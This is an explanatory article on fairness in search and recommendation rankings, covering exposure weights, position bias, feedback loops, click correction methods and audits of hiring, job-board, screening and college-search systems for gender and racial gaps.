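# Fairness constraints in search and recommendation rankings

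## How a ranking distributes attention

Fairness constraints in ranking are rules on how a search engine, news feed or recommender system may order people or things. They exist because people read a list from the top and many stop early, so two job applicants of nearly equal merit can have very different chances of a phone call if one is listed first and the other sixth. Online services now rank job seekers, sellers, holiday lets and possible romantic partners as well as documents, and for many of those a low position means lost income. A constraint shifts some attention towards a group or towards individuals, and usually makes the list slightly less useful to the person searching.

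### From query to page

Large systems build a list in stages, because running a slow model on millions of items would take far longer than a user will wait. *UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence as used at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. A fast first stage, retrieval, selects thousands of items from millions. A ranking model then scores these using more detailed information, and a last stage combines the results into a page.

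LinkedIn's search works similarly, as *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a recruiter types a few words describing a data engineer, one layer of software turns the short, ambiguous text into structured attributes. The retriever represents the query and the members' profiles as vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and selects the profiles nearest to the query. A small language model scores the top 250, predicting their relevance and the searcher's likely actions, such as sending a message. The system applies business rules and company policy last, before showing the results.

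Relevance means how well an item answers a query or suits a user. It is nearly always a model's estimate, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1. To train such a model at the job site Indeed, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade pairs of jobs and candidates from 1 to 5, then trained a smaller model on those grades, as described in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*. The smaller model assigns a probability to each grade, and the score is the average grade weighted by those probabilities. For example, 60% on grade 4 and 40% on grade 5 gives a score of 4.4.

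An operator can re-rank items after a model has scored them and before they are displayed. Re-ranking does not require retraining the model, so it is a convenient place to apply a fairness constraint. However, a re-ranker can only reorder the candidates it receives, so it cannot help a person whom the retriever missed.

Generative recommenders, a newer type, produce item identifiers one after another, much as a language model produces words. Most still serve as the retrieval stage of an ordinary pipeline, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), but systems in the family that began with OneRec work without the funnel and show their first few outputs directly to the user.

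### Why systems sort by relevance

Once the items have scores, the standard rule for ordering them is the probability ranking principle, which sorts them by decreasing probability of relevance. To see why, suppose a list's usefulness is the sum, over all its items, of relevance times a weight that decreases down the list. If a more relevant item is below a less relevant one, swapping them raises the sum by the difference in relevance times the difference in weight, both of which are positive. The sum is therefore highest when the list is sorted by relevance. Singh and Joachims (2018) point out in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* that this holds for any weights that decrease with rank, which covers most of the measures in common use.

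The principle holds only under certain conditions. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval), wrote that the main difficulty is that it treats each document independently of the rest. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, consider it safe for an individual user but note that counter-examples appear when the probabilities describe a population of users. Suppose 60% of the people who type "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car. Every good page about the animal then has a relevance of 0.6 and every good page about the car 0.4, so sorting by relevance fills the top of the list with pages about the animal and leaves the other 40% of users with nothing useful there. Putting one page of each kind in the first two places would serve both groups.

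The second limitation of sorting, and the one that matters for fairness, is that it maximises only the benefit to the user. Singh and Joachims see little reason to grant strong rights to the books in a library when a reader is looking for one, but they think the case is different when the items are job candidates.

### Position bias and exposure

Position bias is the tendency of users to give far more attention to the top of a list than to the rest, regardless of which items are there. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) describes the consequence that most concerns engineers, which is that clicks are biased signals of relevance because they partly reflect an item's position.

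Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they answered ten questions using Google. In the first phase, with usable recordings from 29 people, the students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked substantially more often on the first. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where the visible screen ended. In the second phase, the researchers reversed the order of the results for some participants, none of whom suspected it. The average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. If clicks had depended only on the documents, reversing a list of ten would have moved that average to about 8.3. Participants who saw the reversed order looked at more results before choosing, but they still clicked much nearer the top than where the good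 results now were.

Only five people saw reversed lists, so the exact figures deserve little weight. An overlapping team, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, also found in *In Google we trust* that students strongly favoured higher links even when the summaries of those links were less relevant. In *Antitrust*, the press release on its €2.42 billion fine against Google, the European Commission (2017) reported that about 35% of clicks in desktop search go to the top result and about 1% to the first result on page two. Some of that difference arises because better results tend to rank higher. Stronger evidence that position itself matters is that moving the same result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half.

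An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from its position in the ranking. To compute it, researchers give each rank a weight, most often 1/log₂(1 + rank), which is 1 for first place, 0.631 for second and 0.5 for third. If an item always holds the same rank, its exposure is that rank's weight. If the system varies the order, the item's exposure is the average of these weights, weighted by how often it holds each rank. For example, an item that is first half the time and second the other half has an exposure of 0.815. A group's exposure is the average of its members' exposures.

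This curve is a convention, and it fits the evidence better near the top of a ranking than further down. The weight halves between first and third place, as clicks did in the Commission's figures. At rank 11, the top of a second page, the weight is still 0.279, more than a quarter of that for first place, while clicks in the Commission's figures fall to about one thirty-fifth. Lower relevance must explain part of the difference, but the standard weights probably overstate the attention that results low in a long list receive. They will therefore tend to understate the gap between groups if one group is mostly on page two.

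On some screens, a single downward curve is the wrong model of attention. Streaming services show titles in carousels, rows that the viewer swipes sideways. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films on a mock-up of such a service, 2,375 screens in all. Attention fell from top to bottom, but across the first page of the carousels it had a second peak at the top right, and on the pages people reached by swiping it declined from right to left. The study covered only one interface and one task, but it suggests that anyone checking a streaming service for fairness should measure attention before computing exposure. Singh and Joachims's definitions allow this, because measured weights can replace the logarithm.

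### Six applicants

The same weights can also score a whole list. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies the relevance of each item by the weight of its rank and adds up the products. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives normalised DCG (nDCG), which is at most 1 and lets researchers compare scores across queries. A suffix such as @10 means only the first ten places count.

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem of fairness with a service that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who issue the query would find that applicant relevant. Sorted by relevance, the list looks like this:

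| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Weight (exposure) | Contribution to DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man A | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| 2 | Man B | 0.81 | 0.631 | 0.511 |
| 3 | Man C | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 | Woman A | 0.79 | 0.431 | 0.340 |
| 5 | Woman B | 0.78 | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| 6 | Woman C | 0.77 | 0.356 | 0.274 |

The last column adds up to a DCG of 2.647. The average relevance is 0.81 for the men and 0.78 for the women, a difference of less than 4%. Their average exposures are 0.710 and 0.391, so the women get 45% less attention.

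(Singh and Joachims print slightly lower relevances, in two versions, and put the women's shortfall at 30%. Their published results fit the values in the table. Those values give their DCG of 3.8193 if one uses natural logarithms, and also their figure of 1.7483 for the men's exposure per unit of relevance divided by the women's. With the weights they state, the shortfall is 45% whatever the base of the logarithm.)

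Reversing the list puts the least relevant woman first and the most relevant man last. This is the worst possible order, yet its DCG is 2.607, only about 1.5% below the best. The order of these six people therefore matters little to the employer but a great deal to the applicants. Swapping Man C and Woman A lowers DCG by 0.0007 and raises her exposure by 16%. This imbalance makes constraints attractive. Singh and Joachims's solution, which gives both groups equal average exposure, lowers DCG by less than half a percent. This example favors constraints, though. If the women's relevances were close to zero, moving them up would greatly reduce the ranking's value to the employer.

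Her gain is also his loss. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), treats this dependence as the crucial difference from classification, where a model labels each item independently. A bank classifying loan applications, for example, can in principle approve every sound one. In a ranking, the six places above have a total weight of 3.305 whoever fills them, so a constraint can only change how that weight is divided.

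### Who has a stake, and what counts as fair

The employer in the example is the user of the ranking, and the applicants are its providers. A provider is the person or organization behind a ranked item, such as a seller, artist or publisher. In hiring the roles overlap, because applicants also choose employers. In Wang and colleagues' training labels, for example, a match gets the top grade only when the job and the candidate suit each other. The platform depends on the activity of both sides and bears the legal and reputational risk. It may also be a provider. The European Commission fined Google for placing its own comparison-shopping service at or near the top of the results while the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four.

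Most of the research is about how a ranking treats a protected group. In law, this means a group that legislation shields from discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, age, disability, religion or national origin. Singh and Joachims use the term more loosely and also apply their method to news sources. Zehlike and colleagues grant that some of the algorithms can also be applied to things, but hold that the concept of fairness applies mainly where the data describe people.

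Group fairness compares averages between groups, as in the 0.710 and 0.391 above. Individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment. The steepest drop in exposure between neighbours in the list is from Man A to Man B, who differ by 0.01 in relevance and by 0.369 in exposure. Comparing men with women does not detect this gap, because both applicants are men. Singh and Joachims observe that a constraint on groups can leave such drops within a group unchanged, and that one could treat each applicant as a protected group of one. Individual fairness is hard to apply, however, because people rarely agree on how to measure similarity for a given task, and a relevance score is only as good a measure as the model behind it.

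Fairness is easy to confuse with diversity because both tend to produce more mixed lists. Singh and Joachims distinguish them by who is meant to benefit. Diversification, like sorting by relevance, aims only to benefit the user, though it measures that benefit differently. The jaguar query called for diversity because a mixture served the users better, and if they had all wanted the animal, there would have been no reason to show a car. Under fairness, the ranked items have their own claim to be seen, so Woman A keeps hers even if an employer does not care about variety.

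The terminology does not always follow this distinction. Zehlike and colleagues use "coverage-based diversity" for rules that require enough members of each group near the top of the ranking, but such a rule can also serve a fairness aim. In their account, the rule is a technical device until someone states the values behind it.

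## How a ranking comes to disadvantage a group

The six applicants' scores were correct, and the women still received 45% less attention than the men. In real systems, the scores are often wrong too, and some people never receive a score. Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so a group's small losses at several stages can add up to a large one.

### People the system never scores

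A web search engine can show only the pages its crawler, the program that collects them, has found. Fang, Singh and Tao note in *Fairness in Search Systems* (2024) that crawlers may favour popular pages and those with many incoming links. A new site can therefore be at a disadvantage before anyone types a query.

In hiring, the equivalent is software that discards applications before a recruiter sees them. Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, Britain and Germany. According to Bank Director's *The Applicant Blindspot*, 88% of employers agreed that such filters exclude capable people whose CVs do not match the stated criteria. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) lists carers and immigrants among the people whom employers disproportionately overlook. These are employers'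 opinions, not a count of people who lost a job this way. A rule that demands recent experience, for example, removes many people who have spent years looking after a relative, although it mentions neither sex nor family.

Retrieval also affects how many chances an item gets. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten users and ten providers. Each user gets a list of four candidates and looks only at the first. Sorting by relevance puts every provider first for exactly one user. However, one provider is on all ten lists, usually in last place, while six others are on only three lists each. If every list is shuffled to try to make the ranking fair, the provider on all ten lists comes first for 2.5 users on average, and each of those six for only 0.75. The team, who worked at Twitter, point out that real systems can produce such uneven lists when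 they fill gaps with popular items.

### What goes into a score

Ranking models learn from records of what people chose or judged to be good, so they also learn those people's prejudices. In 74 of 87 job categories on the Danish job site Jobindex, men were over-represented among the candidates recruiters contacted, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). A model that treated those contacts as examples of good matches would learn the imbalance, whether or not prejudice caused it. Hiring people to judge relevance does not avoid the problem. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) cites a study of image search in which people rated results more highly when the pictures fitted stereotypes.

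Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity may not stop a ranking from disadvantaging a group, because other features can stand in for the column. The standard example of such a proxy is a postcode in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group. In some languages, the ending of a job title can also indicate a person's sex. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) compared the jobs that text-matching models returned for the masculine and feminine forms of the same titles. One model's top 20 matches for the Spanish "abogado" (male lawyer) included two junior titles, such as assistant, while its top 20 for "abogada" (female lawyer) included eight, among them an internship. The researchers picked this pair because it differed most. They also used off-the-shelf models that received only the title,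 so a full recruitment system might do better. Still, all five models they tested ranked jobs differently for the two forms.

A ranking can also disadvantage a group when its model accurately predicts something other than merit. Jobindex's recruiters rarely learn who was hired, but they see what share of the people they contacted responded positively. Suppose an engineer therefore uses replies to measure success. Two candidates would do the job equally well, but one replies to 40% of messages and the other, who can't check a phone during shifts, replies to 20%. A score that multiplies suitability by the chance of a reply will be twice as high for the first candidate.

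Cost can have a similar effect. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Young women cost more to reach because advertisers prize them as an audience, so an algorithm that optimized only for cost-effectiveness showed the ad to fewer women. According to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian university centre, 20% more men than women saw the ad. The women were the audience rather than the items being ranked, but a marketplace that ranked sellers partly by profit margin could disadvantage a group of sellers in the same way.

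### How a small lead grows

As with the six applicants, sorting can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in exposure, and this happens again for every user who gets the same list. Bower and colleagues note that because the scores are only estimates, the higher-ranked item may even be less relevant than the one below it.

The extra attention then produces extra clicks, which affect later rankings. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this feedback loop with a news site that has 20 new articles and no data about them. The first visitor sees them in random order and reads, say, the third. That article now has one read and the others have none, so the site puts it first for the next visitor. More people notice and read it there, and those reads keep it on top. A system that retrains its model on last week's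 clicks can go through the same cycle more slowly.

Take two articles, A and B, each of which would interest 40% of readers. Every reader looks at the first place, and half of them also look at the second. The site has 100 readers a day, and each morning it puts the article with more clicks first. These are the average results:

| Day | First place | New clicks on A | New clicks on B | Total for A | Total for B |
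|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, by coin toss | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | A | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | A | 40 | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| 30 | A | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 600 |

After a month, A looks twice as good as B, and more data will not change that. Even if B were a somewhat better article, it would have stayed in second place, because from there it would have to interest more than 80% of readers to collect clicks faster than A.

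B also rarely catches up by chance. Suppose the site reorders the articles after every reader, and a reader's decisions about the two are independent. The leading article then extends its lead by one click with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and its lead shrinks by one with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chance that a one-click lead ever disappears is 0.12/0.32, or 37.5%. For a five-click lead, it is 0.375 to the fifth power, or less than 1%. On average, one of the articles gains a five-click lead after about 21 readers.

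The initial ranking usually comes from an existing model, so unlike a random order, it can favour one group. If biased labels or a proxy have slightly lowered a group's scores, its members will repeatedly start lower, and the clicks will then seem to confirm the model's ranking. People also tend to choose what others have already chosen. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fair ranking* that a lack of early exposure can threaten small providers' survival, in which case a later correction would come too late.

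### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommender systems to show a few popular items very often and most others rarely. It comes partly from collaborative filtering, a common technique that predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. An item that few people have rated appears in few of those histories, so the system seldom recommends it, and it gets few new ratings.

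In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated this process with about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked some of them, and the researchers added the picks to the data for the next round. With all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average and covered a smaller share of the catalogue. Men had supplied three-quarters of the original ratings. Over the rounds, the women's recorded tastes moved towards those of the whole, mostly male population and changed more than the men's did.

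However, the simulated users chose films by their position on the list and never rejected one because they disliked its genre. This makes the loop stronger than it would be with real people, so the direction of these results is more believable than their size.

The same process can affect the people who make the items. Pitoura and colleagues cite an analysis of 330,000 listeners on one music service, in which women artists received 25% of the listening. Taste and the number of women recording music may both contribute to that figure. But a recommender that learns from these records starts with three times as much data about men's music, and its suggestions then influence the next set of records.

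### Correcting clicks for position

If engineers know how many people look at each position, they can undo its effect on clicks. The usual method is inverse-propensity weighting, which Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) applied to rankings in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. An item's propensity is the probability that a user looked at it, given its position. Each click counts as 1 divided by that probability:

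estimated relevance = (sum of 1/propensity over all clicks) / number of users

Article B got 20 clicks from 100 readers at a propensity of 0.5, so its estimated relevance is (20 × 2)/100 = 0.4. Article A's is (40 × 1)/100, also 0.4. The method works because the average number of clicks is relevance times propensity times the number of readers, and the weighting cancels the propensity.

For a week, the researchers swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 places. Because the same result now appeared in different places, the change in its clicks showed how much attention each place got, known as its propensity. The lowest propensity was about 0.12. The researchers then trained a ranker on three weeks of clicks corrected for propensity, and it beat the site's hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison.

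The propensity correction works only if every relevant item has some chance of being seen. An applicant dropped at retrieval gets no clicks to weight. A click at a propensity of 0.12 counts more than eight times as much as one at the top, so a few chance clicks at rarely seen positions can distort the estimate. In tests by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected method did better when there was little data. Engineers often respond by setting a minimum propensity, which makes the estimates steadier but undercounts clicks at the bottom of the list, to the disadvantage of a group whose members are mostly there.

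Many companies would rather not swap results, and instead train a model to estimate both attention and relevance from ordinary logs. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that this works only if the same items have appeared in several places or similar items have appeared in different places. Of the two articles, A was always first and B always second, so their 40 and 20 daily clicks can't show whether the articles are equally good and second place gets half the attention, or everyone looks at both places and B is half as interesting.

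Results on real data have been disappointing. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested several corrections on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, where they found clear position bias. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts. Experts and users may want different things, so this does not prove that the corrected scores were worse for users, but an operator should not assume that the correction has worked. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) found that no existing method can guarantee unbiased results for every plausible way people click.

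The most important limitation of position weighting for fairness is that, even when it works perfectly, it doesn't remove employers' own bias from the click data. Suppose that employers click on 10% of the men they look at and 8% of the equally qualified women. Weighting by position gives estimates of 0.10 and 0.08, which accurately reflect employers' behavior but underrate the women relative to the men.

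### Slower learning about rarer names

Unequal results can arise even when users treat both groups alike and nobody intends a difference. In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) followed up an earlier finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more ads suggesting a criminal record. They bought 865 Google ad campaigns, each tied to one full name. Half the names were typically Black and half typically white, and all the campaigns showed the same ad for information about government jobs.

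Google gives each ad a quality score, based largely on how often it expects people to click, and may stop showing an ad with a low score. An ad needs some views before Google can score it. White names are more common and people search for them more often, so ad campaigns for white names averaged 88 views over six weeks, compared with 13 for Black names. By the end, Google had scored 95% of the white-name campaigns and 74% of the Black-name ones, and every score was low. As a result, 22% of the Black-name campaigns could still appear, compared with 11% of the white-name ones. Users had clicked at almost the same rate, 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names.

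Some campaigns, mostly those for Black names, had never appeared. Excluding them narrows the gap to 19% against 11%. When the researchers accounted for how often people searched for each name and how often the ad had appeared, the original gap of 11 percentage points fell to under 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Slow learning therefore seems to explain most of the difference, though perhaps not all of it. It also does not fully explain the criminal-record ads, since the advertisers' own choices may have contributed.

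A system can make the same number of mistakes for each group and still put members of a smaller group at greater risk. Lambrecht and Tucker give an example in which the algorithm needs 100 views from each group to reject a bad ad. If one group has 300 members and the other 3,000, then 100 people in each see the ad, which is 33% of the smaller group and 3% of the larger. They argue that the individual's risk is what matters, and it is hard to see why equal totals should satisfy a member of the smaller group.

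Slow learning can help a small group if the ad is useful. In a second experiment, the researchers advertised information about employment discrimination. Within a day, Google had given the ad a low score for searches about discrimination against Jews (after 18 views) and Muslims (after 20 views), but the ad could still appear for most of the less-searched religions.

### Wrong scores and unequal attention

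All of these causes except position make the scores wrong or leave people without a score. Position can disadvantage a group even when the scores are right, as it did with the six applicants. Morik and colleagues describe a news site whose relevance scores match its readers' preferences exactly. Of its readers, 51% want only the ten right-leaning articles and 49% want only the ten left-leaning ones. Sorting by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles in the first ten places. With the usual weights, the left-leaning articles get 45% less exposure although they are only 4% less relevant, about the same penalty as the women in the list of six.

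The ranking of the left-leaning articles contains no error, so better data cannot help them. The site has to divide attention differently, for example by varying which group comes first. The "abogada" gets worse matches because of a fault in the model, so engineers can look for better labels, remove the proxy or correct the click data. They should then check the results for each group, because average relevance can improve while the gap between groups stays the same.

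Confusing the two problems can lead an operator to choose the wrong constraint. A rule that gives each group exposure in proportion to its relevance scores would help the left-leaning articles, but if a model underrates women, the same rule will give them too little exposure and the ranking will still count as fair. A rule that gives both groups equal exposure does not use the scores to divide exposure between them, so it can offset a bias that nobody has found, but it also overrides real differences in relevance where the scores are right.

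## What audits of live systems have found

An operator who suspects that a ranking disadvantages a group can inspect the scores and the training data, but outsiders usually can't. Researchers who audit a live system instead enter searches or open accounts, record what appears, and infer from the results how the system treats different groups. Some collect the ranking positions of real people and adjust statistically for differences in their profiles. This gives large samples, but the men and women in them may differ in ways the profiles don't record. Others invent pairs of users who are identical except for one trait, such as sex, and compare what the two see. This removes the hidden differences, but the results describe only the kinds of people the auditors invented.

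Auditors have found small gaps in the order of results in hiring. They have found larger gaps in screening and in searches whose results depend on where a person lives.

### Men and women in CV search

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, studied the candidate search tools that Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder offer recruiters. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, recorded about 855,000 candidates, and used first names to estimate the probability that each candidate was a man. They then used a regression to predict each candidate's rank from that probability and the visible parts of the profile, such as education, experience and how well the current job title matched the query.

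Men ranked slightly higher on all three sites. The regression predicts the base-2 logarithm of the rank, so a coefficient of −1 would halve the rank number. In the first 1,000 results, the coefficient for being a man was −0.019 on Indeed, −0.043 on Monster and −0.039 on CareerBuilder. If a woman ranks 100th, a man with the same visible features would rank about 99th on Indeed and 97th on the other two sites. The team's largest estimate, for the first 100 results on CareerBuilder, would put a man 19th if a woman with the same visible features ranks 20th.

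With the usual weights, Monster's coefficient gives a man near rank 10 about 1% more exposure. By comparison, the women in the list of six applicants lost 45%. On Indeed, the date a candidate last updated a CV affected the ranking about a hundred times as much as sex did.

As a check, the team compared only men and women who appeared in searches for the same job title and city and had closely similar profiles. On CareerBuilder, the average rank in the full data was 210 for men and 248 for women. Among the matched candidates, the averages were 290.3 and 291.1, so nearly all of the 38-place gap came from men and women appearing in different searches or having different CVs. On Indeed, the matched men ranked on average three places lower than the women in the first 1,000 results, although men were still marginally ahead in the regression, which gives more weight to differences near the top.

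Chen and colleagues ran 12 such regressions. The coefficient favoured men in all of them and was statistically significant in 11. But the regressions share much of their data, and with samples this large even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative than how many regressions agree. The team also concluded that the rankings did not use inferred gender as an explicit feature. The remaining possible causes are a proxy for gender and some real difference between men and women that the profiles did not show.

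Whether a small difference in rank is unfair also depends on how far down recruiters read. In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) analyzed the 412 lists with at least 100 candidates in the data for one of the three sites. They assumed that attention falls by a fixed percentage with each place, and tested whether any such percentage would give women a share of attention close to their share of the list. They found one for about 92% of the lists. Some 6% of the lists seemed to be biased against women whatever the percentage, and 3% against men. These figures count a list as unfair when the shares differ by more than one standard error, which happens easily by chance. No list was unfair when the threshold was two standard errors.

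The percentage by which attention falls with each place can change which group a ranking favours. Suppose a list of six runs woman, man, man, man, woman, woman. If a hurried recruiter's attention halves with each place, the women get 56% of it, so the list is biased towards them. If a patient recruiter's attention falls by only a tenth each time, the women get 48%, so the list is slightly biased against them.

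Researchers queried a dating service from one account for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles. White people held first place in 54% of the lists, although they made up 48% of the profiles shown on average. Black people appeared more often than expected in the other high places. If viewers look at little beyond the top, more lists shortchange Black users than other users. If viewers look at 30% to 45% of the profiles, more lists shortchange other users than Black users. The researchers used software to guess race from photographs, and they presented the results as a demonstration of their method, not as a verdict on the service.

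### Identical profiles, different jobs

Job boards can also rank vacancies for job seekers. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited these rankings on the four largest boards in China. On each board they created 560 fictitious job seekers, covering 35 kinds of job in four cities. The profiles came in pairs, a man and a woman with the same education, experience, current job and salary, who differed only in name and declared sex. The researchers logged in to both profiles in a pair at the same moment and saved the vacancies shown to each. Over the following weeks, they also used every profile to apply three times to the top ten jobs on its list, to see whether the recommendations changed.

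The 2,240 profiles received 177,320 recommendations, and 87.6% of the advertisements were the same for both members of a pair. Among the remaining 12.4%, jobs shown only to the man paid 1.54% more than jobs shown only to the woman and called for 0.17 years more experience. Averaged over the whole lists, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, or roughly 390 yuan a year on an average posted salary of about 206,000 yuan. They also called for 0.9% less experience and were 1% less likely to come from firms with more than 1,000 workers. Education requirements did not differ measurably.

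The wording of the advertisements also differed. Those recommended to women more often asked for patience, carefulness or good looks, while those that only men saw more often mentioned "leadership" and "work under pressure". Zhang and Kuhn scored each advertisement for stereotypically female content and found a gap of 0.07 standard deviations, which is again small.

This design identifies causes better than any based on real CVs. The gaps appeared at the first login, before any profile had clicked on a job or any recruiter could have reacted to a profile. Since nothing else differed within a pair, the boards' software must have been using the declared sex or the name. Chinese law does not explicitly prohibit this. The gap in stereotypically female content then grew as the profiles applied for jobs and recruiters viewed them. This fits the feedback loops that simulations predict, although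 the researchers call part of this evidence only suggestive.

The audit's main weakness is that both members of every pair asked for the same narrow occupation in the same city. The boards mostly followed those requests, so the audit could hardly have detected a board that steers women out of engineering and into administration. The invented applicants also applied to whatever was at the top. A real woman might see more or fewer stereotyped advertisements next time, depending on whether she liked or ignored them. Some of the 12.4% may be ordinary variation that two identical men would also experience. Random variation is a less likely explanation for the pay gap, because it would not consistently favour men.

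### Four million screened applications

The largest audit in hiring measures which applicants get through to a recruiter, a step that comes before ranking. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend". A score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend", and a recruiter is then unlikely to look at the application.

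As a rule of thumb, US regulators consider such decisions to have an "adverse impact" if a group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Adverse impact can justify an investigation. Across all positions together, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported the same conclusion.

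The rule is meant for one job at a time, however, and Bommasani and colleagues found a different picture when they applied it that way:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to white selection rate, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |

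If these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. The percentages of positions are corrected for the number of tests, since some tests would show a difference by chance. Without the correction, the percentages would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

To explain how pooling can hide this, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same team, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

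| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The total passes the test perfectly even though each job fails it. In the real data, though, opposite biases can't have cancelled each other out much, because only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling mostly averaged the positions with large gaps together with many others that had smaller ones.

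A difference too small to be statistically significant among 40 applicants can be significant among thousands, so the positions that fail will tend to be the large ones. This may partly explain why a tenth of the positions account for 25.9% of the applications.

This audit has different weaknesses from the others. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the data come from a single vendor with an unusual method. Many applicants were outside the United States, and American racial categories may fit them badly. Some employers saw finer grades than yes or no, and nobody recorded whom they hired.

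The team also compared each person's results across several employers and found that 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none. If every application had independently carried the average 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 3%. A comparison that allowed for the positions' different rejection rates still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them. By contrast, when researchers in an earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the firms' decisions were independent.

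When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But few people apply for that many kinds of job, so an applicant could still be rejected from every job they applied for.

### Pictures, colleges and advertisements

A more basic difficulty in auditing general search engines is deciding what the results should look like. Kay and colleagues (2015) searched Google Images for the names of occupations. According to Sapiezynski and colleagues' summary, the results showed men and women in stereotypical roles and reinforced those stereotypes in viewers. Kay's team measured the average share of each sex among the pictures. This measure does not depend on order, so a page with all its women in the last row would score the same as one with all of them in the first.

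Balance between the parties is a natural standard for political searches, but whether results meet it again depends on how far down the page people read. Sapiezynski and colleagues used a collection of Google results for 1,443 queries, in which each website had a score for whether Democratic or Republican voters shared it more. For "medicare reform", the first result was from a strongly conservative outlet but nearly all the others came from sites that Democrats favoured, so the results shifted from conservative to liberal overall as a reader continued down the page. The results for "financial regulation" were neutral however far one read. The team chose these queries as illustrations, so they don't show how often Google's results lean either way.

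The gaps are much larger in an audit of college searches by the sociologists Lincoln Quillian and Carson Phillips of Northwestern University, which the *Washington Monthly* reported in August 2026. Over eight weeks in the winter of 2023–24, they simulated searches for college-related terms from every US zip code with more than 100 residents. They sorted the colleges in the unpaid results into four classes by completion rates, loan defaults, graduates' earnings and social mobility. Colleges with poor outcomes made up about 30% of the results in zip codes with household incomes of $50,000 and less than 10% in those with incomes above $150,000. Affluent students were up to three times as likely to see the colleges with the best outcomes. A repeat in 2025 with Google's AI summaries gave similar results.

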